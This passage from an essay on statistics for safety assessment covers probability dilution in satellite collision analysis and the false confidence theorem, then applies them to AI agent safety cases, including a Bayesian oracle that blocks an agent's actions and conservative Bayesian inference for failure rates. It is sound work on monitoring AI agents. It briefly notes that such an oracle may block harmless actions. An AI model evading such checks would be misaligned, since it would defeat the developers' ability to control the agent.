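If S is ten times R, the highest possible probability of collision is 0.5 per cent. Operators will therefore compute at least a 99.5 per cent probability of safety even if the objects are about to collide head-on. If worse tracking makes S a hundred times R, the maximum falls to 0.005 per cent. This effect, in which poor data make a collision seem less likely, is called probability dilution. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) reports that S is usually more than ten times R in practice.

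Operators can compensate by treating small probabilities as dangerous. NASA's conjunction team classed probabilities above 0.00044 as high risk. For a head-on collision, the chance of no warning is roughly this threshold divided by the highest probability possible at a given S. The threshold detects 91.2 per cent of such collisions at S = 10R and 64.8 per cent at S = 20R. It detects none above about S = 34R, which is about 170 metres for objects with a combined radius of five metres.

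*Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of objects on a direct collision course, with R at 10 metres and S at 100 metres. In 2 per cent of 10,000 simulated predictions, the collision probability was below 0.0001, a common threshold for dismissing a warning. An operator who took 0.0001 to be the chance of missing a collision would underestimate that chance by a factor of 200.

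Balch and colleagues prove the false confidence theorem for posteriors with a bounded, continuous density. Whatever the true parameter value, some false statement about it is almost certain to receive a posterior probability close to 1. An example is the statement that the parameter lies outside a very small region around its true value. The posterior usually puts little probability on that region, so it gives this false statement a high probability.

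Martin (2019) acknowledges in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* that many such statements are of no practical interest. But a satellite operator does care about the statement "the other satellite is outside this small disc". Martin finds that the troublesome statements usually concern a nonlinear function of the parameters, such as a distance or a ratio. In one simulation, he drew ten readings from a normal distribution whose standard deviation was ten times its mean. The posterior often assigned a probability close to 1 to the false statement that the ratio of standard deviation to mean was at most nine, even though the prior was designed for estimating that ratio.

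Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, attribute the satellite problem to combining a vague prior with a nonlinear quantity. A prior that is flat over positions puts more weight on larger distances. It gives a ring between 100 and 101 metres from the centre 201 times the weight of the disc within one metre. Cunen and colleagues instead use a confidence distribution, derived from how the estimated distance varies over repeated data sets. With R = 2, S = 2.5 and an estimated distance of 5, the confidence in a collision is 22 per cent, compared with a Bayesian probability of about 5 per cent.

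The Bayesian figure of 0.5 per cent can still be the correct frequency of collisions among encounters with the same data if passing objects really are spread evenly over a large area, because near misses then greatly outnumber collisions. Martin accepts that false confidence is no concern with a genuine prior. Carpenter and colleagues find that replacing the infinite flat prior with one limited to the region that operators screen usually makes little difference. Under that limited prior, the chance of a collision before tracking is often about 1 in a million. The Bayesian probability is then the share of these encounters that end in collision, while the detection rate is the share of collisions that trigger a warning.

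The prior may not match the real encounters. Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that adding up these probabilities may not give the true long-term frequency of collisions.

Carpenter and colleagues prefer to test the hypothesis that the objects will collide, and to dismiss the warning only if the data reject that hypothesis. A test at the 1 per cent level misses about 1 per cent of collisions, however poor the tracking. But if S is one kilometre, the test triggers a warning whenever the estimated distance is less than about three kilometres. False alarms use fuel and interrupt missions, and there can be hundreds a year. Dozens of close encounters occur every day, but only one collision in low Earth orbit, in 2009, counts as a missed detection.

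In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman concede that the Bayesian probability of collision can create a false sense of safety, but conclude that operators deciding whether to move a satellite should treat it no differently in the dilution region. Cunen and colleagues explain that experienced operators take a high probability as a sign of danger but not a low one as proof of safety. In *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, Hejduk and Snow (2024) add that many proposals to replace the probability of collision do not address the practical problems of adopting them.

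A safety case for an AI agent depends on low probabilities of harm. If the developer has few relevant tests and a vague prior over a wide range of behaviour, the probability of one specific kind of harmful behaviour may be low simply because the prior is spread over so many possibilities. The developer should therefore also calculate how often the same analysis would give such a low probability for an agent that really was dangerous.

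### The Bayesian oracle

Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed a different use of Bayesian probabilities in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). A separate system, the oracle, keeps a posterior over many theories of how the world works. Before the agent acts, the oracle looks for a theory that is still plausible and predicts a high probability of harm, and it blocks the action if it finds one. It does not average the theories' predictions, so a theory with a small posterior probability can still lead it to block the action.

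The justification resembles the betting argument against exchangeability. Let τ* be the true theory, with prior probability π(τ*). If the data come from τ*, the ratio π(τ*)/π(τ* | D) has an expected next value no greater than its present value. It starts at 1, so the probability that it ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

π(τ* | D) ≥ δ × π(τ*) at every stage

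The system can then take the highest probability of harm under any theory whose posterior probability is at least this large. The true theory is one of these, so the true probability of harm cannot be higher than this maximum.

Suppose the true theory has a prior probability of 0.001 and δ is 0.01, which makes the cut-off 0.00001. A theory with a posterior probability of 0.00002 is enough to block an action if it predicts certain disaster. Averaging would give that theory's prediction a weight of only 1 in 50,000. This caution may leave the agent unable to do much, because far-fetched theories can block harmless actions too. The developer must also choose the cut-off without knowing which theory is true or what prior probability it has.

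The bound requires the true theory to be among the candidates and to have a positive prior probability (the M-closed situation). In the laboratory example, every candidate theory assumes an error variance of 1, but the true variance is 4. After many readings, all the plausible theories put the chance of an error larger than four units at about 0.006 per cent, when the true chance is 4.6 per cent. Taking the most pessimistic plausible theory does not help, because they all understate the variance.

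A longer list of theories is less likely to leave out the truth, but each theory then gets less prior probability on average, so the cut-off must fall and more theories can block an action. A theory close to the truth may be good enough for common harms. If its divergence from the truth is 0.001, its probability of harm is off by at most 2.2 percentage points. That error is small enough for judging whether harm has a 30 per cent chance, but too large when the tolerable rate is 1 in 10,000.

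### Conservative Bayesian inference

Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini and other software reliability researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference for assessors who cannot justify a full prior. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

Let p be the agent's failure rate, and suppose the developer wants to show that it is at most b = 0.0001. From the design and inspections, an assessor is 90 per cent sure that p is at most ε = 0.00001. With θ = 0.9, the confidence that p is at most b after n independent tasks without a failure is at least

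θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The least favourable prior puts 90 per cent of the probability at ε, the highest failure rate the statement allows for a good agent. It puts the remaining 10 per cent just above b, where a bad agent is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. Other priors consistent with the assessor's statement give at least as much confidence.

| Evidence before testing | Failure-free tasks needed for 95 per cent confidence |
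|---|---|
| None, using an ordinary statistical test | 30,000 |
| 90 per cent sure that p ≤ 0.00001 | 8,300 |
| 50 per cent sure that p ≤ 0.00001 | 32,700 |

The 90 per cent statement reduces the number of tests needed by more than 20,000, so the result depends heavily on whether that statement is justified. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.0002 has a 19 per cent chance of completing 8,300 tasks without a failure, but only a 0.2 per cent chance of completing 30,000. The method protects against an arbitrary choice of prior but not against an overconfident assessor. Like conformal prediction, it also requires the tested tasks to represent those the agent will face.

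US agencies that use Bayesian evidence also look at error rates. Deliu and Liseo note that clinical trials monitored by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) need explicit control of frequentist errors even if the design is Bayesian. The agency's 2010 guidance on medical devices accepts Bayesian trials and recommends that sponsors calculate, usually by simulation, how often the design would lead to a wrong conclusion. Balch and colleagues report that NASA's conjunction team uses past encounters to set collision probability thresholds that aim for chosen error rates.

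An AI developer could likewise simulate dangerous agents and count how many pass the safety assessment. But the simulations would need to include the right kinds of dangerous behaviour. Unlike medical researchers, who can compare randomly assigned groups of patients, the developer may have no examples of the behaviour that matters most.

### Judging by type of decision

A wrong Bayesian model is usually the more serious failure when an AI system does many similar tasks and each error causes a modest loss. The company cares about the overall error rate, which conformal calibration controls directly if the tasks are exchangeable. If coverage falls, outcomes arrive often enough for the company to notice and recalibrate.

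If the danger lies in a known group of tasks, a conformal guarantee that holds only on average across all tasks is a worse choice than a Bayesian model. The Bayesian model at least gives testable probabilities for those tasks, and it can use information from related tasks when there are few examples. With enough examples, calibrating conformal prediction separately on that group is better than either, because its guarantee for the group holds even if the model is wrong.

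It is harder to judge which failure is worse when the disaster has never happened. If the developer uses an unsupported Bayesian probability to justify releasing the agent, that probability is more dangerous than an infinite conformal limit, which cannot reassure anyone. But the infinite limit does not help the developer choose between two safeguards. A Bayesian model can combine partial evidence about each safeguard, and the developer can check whether the ranking changes under heavier tails or a less favourable prior.

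After an unexpected result, some agents must also revise the probability that their next step will cause damage. Datta and colleagues recommend a full predictive distribution for this purpose. For a sequence of actions, relying only on separate conformal sets is the worse choice, even if each set has the right coverage. If each of 20 steps has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding its limit, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 20 per cent, and the marginal guarantees do not determine the actual figure.
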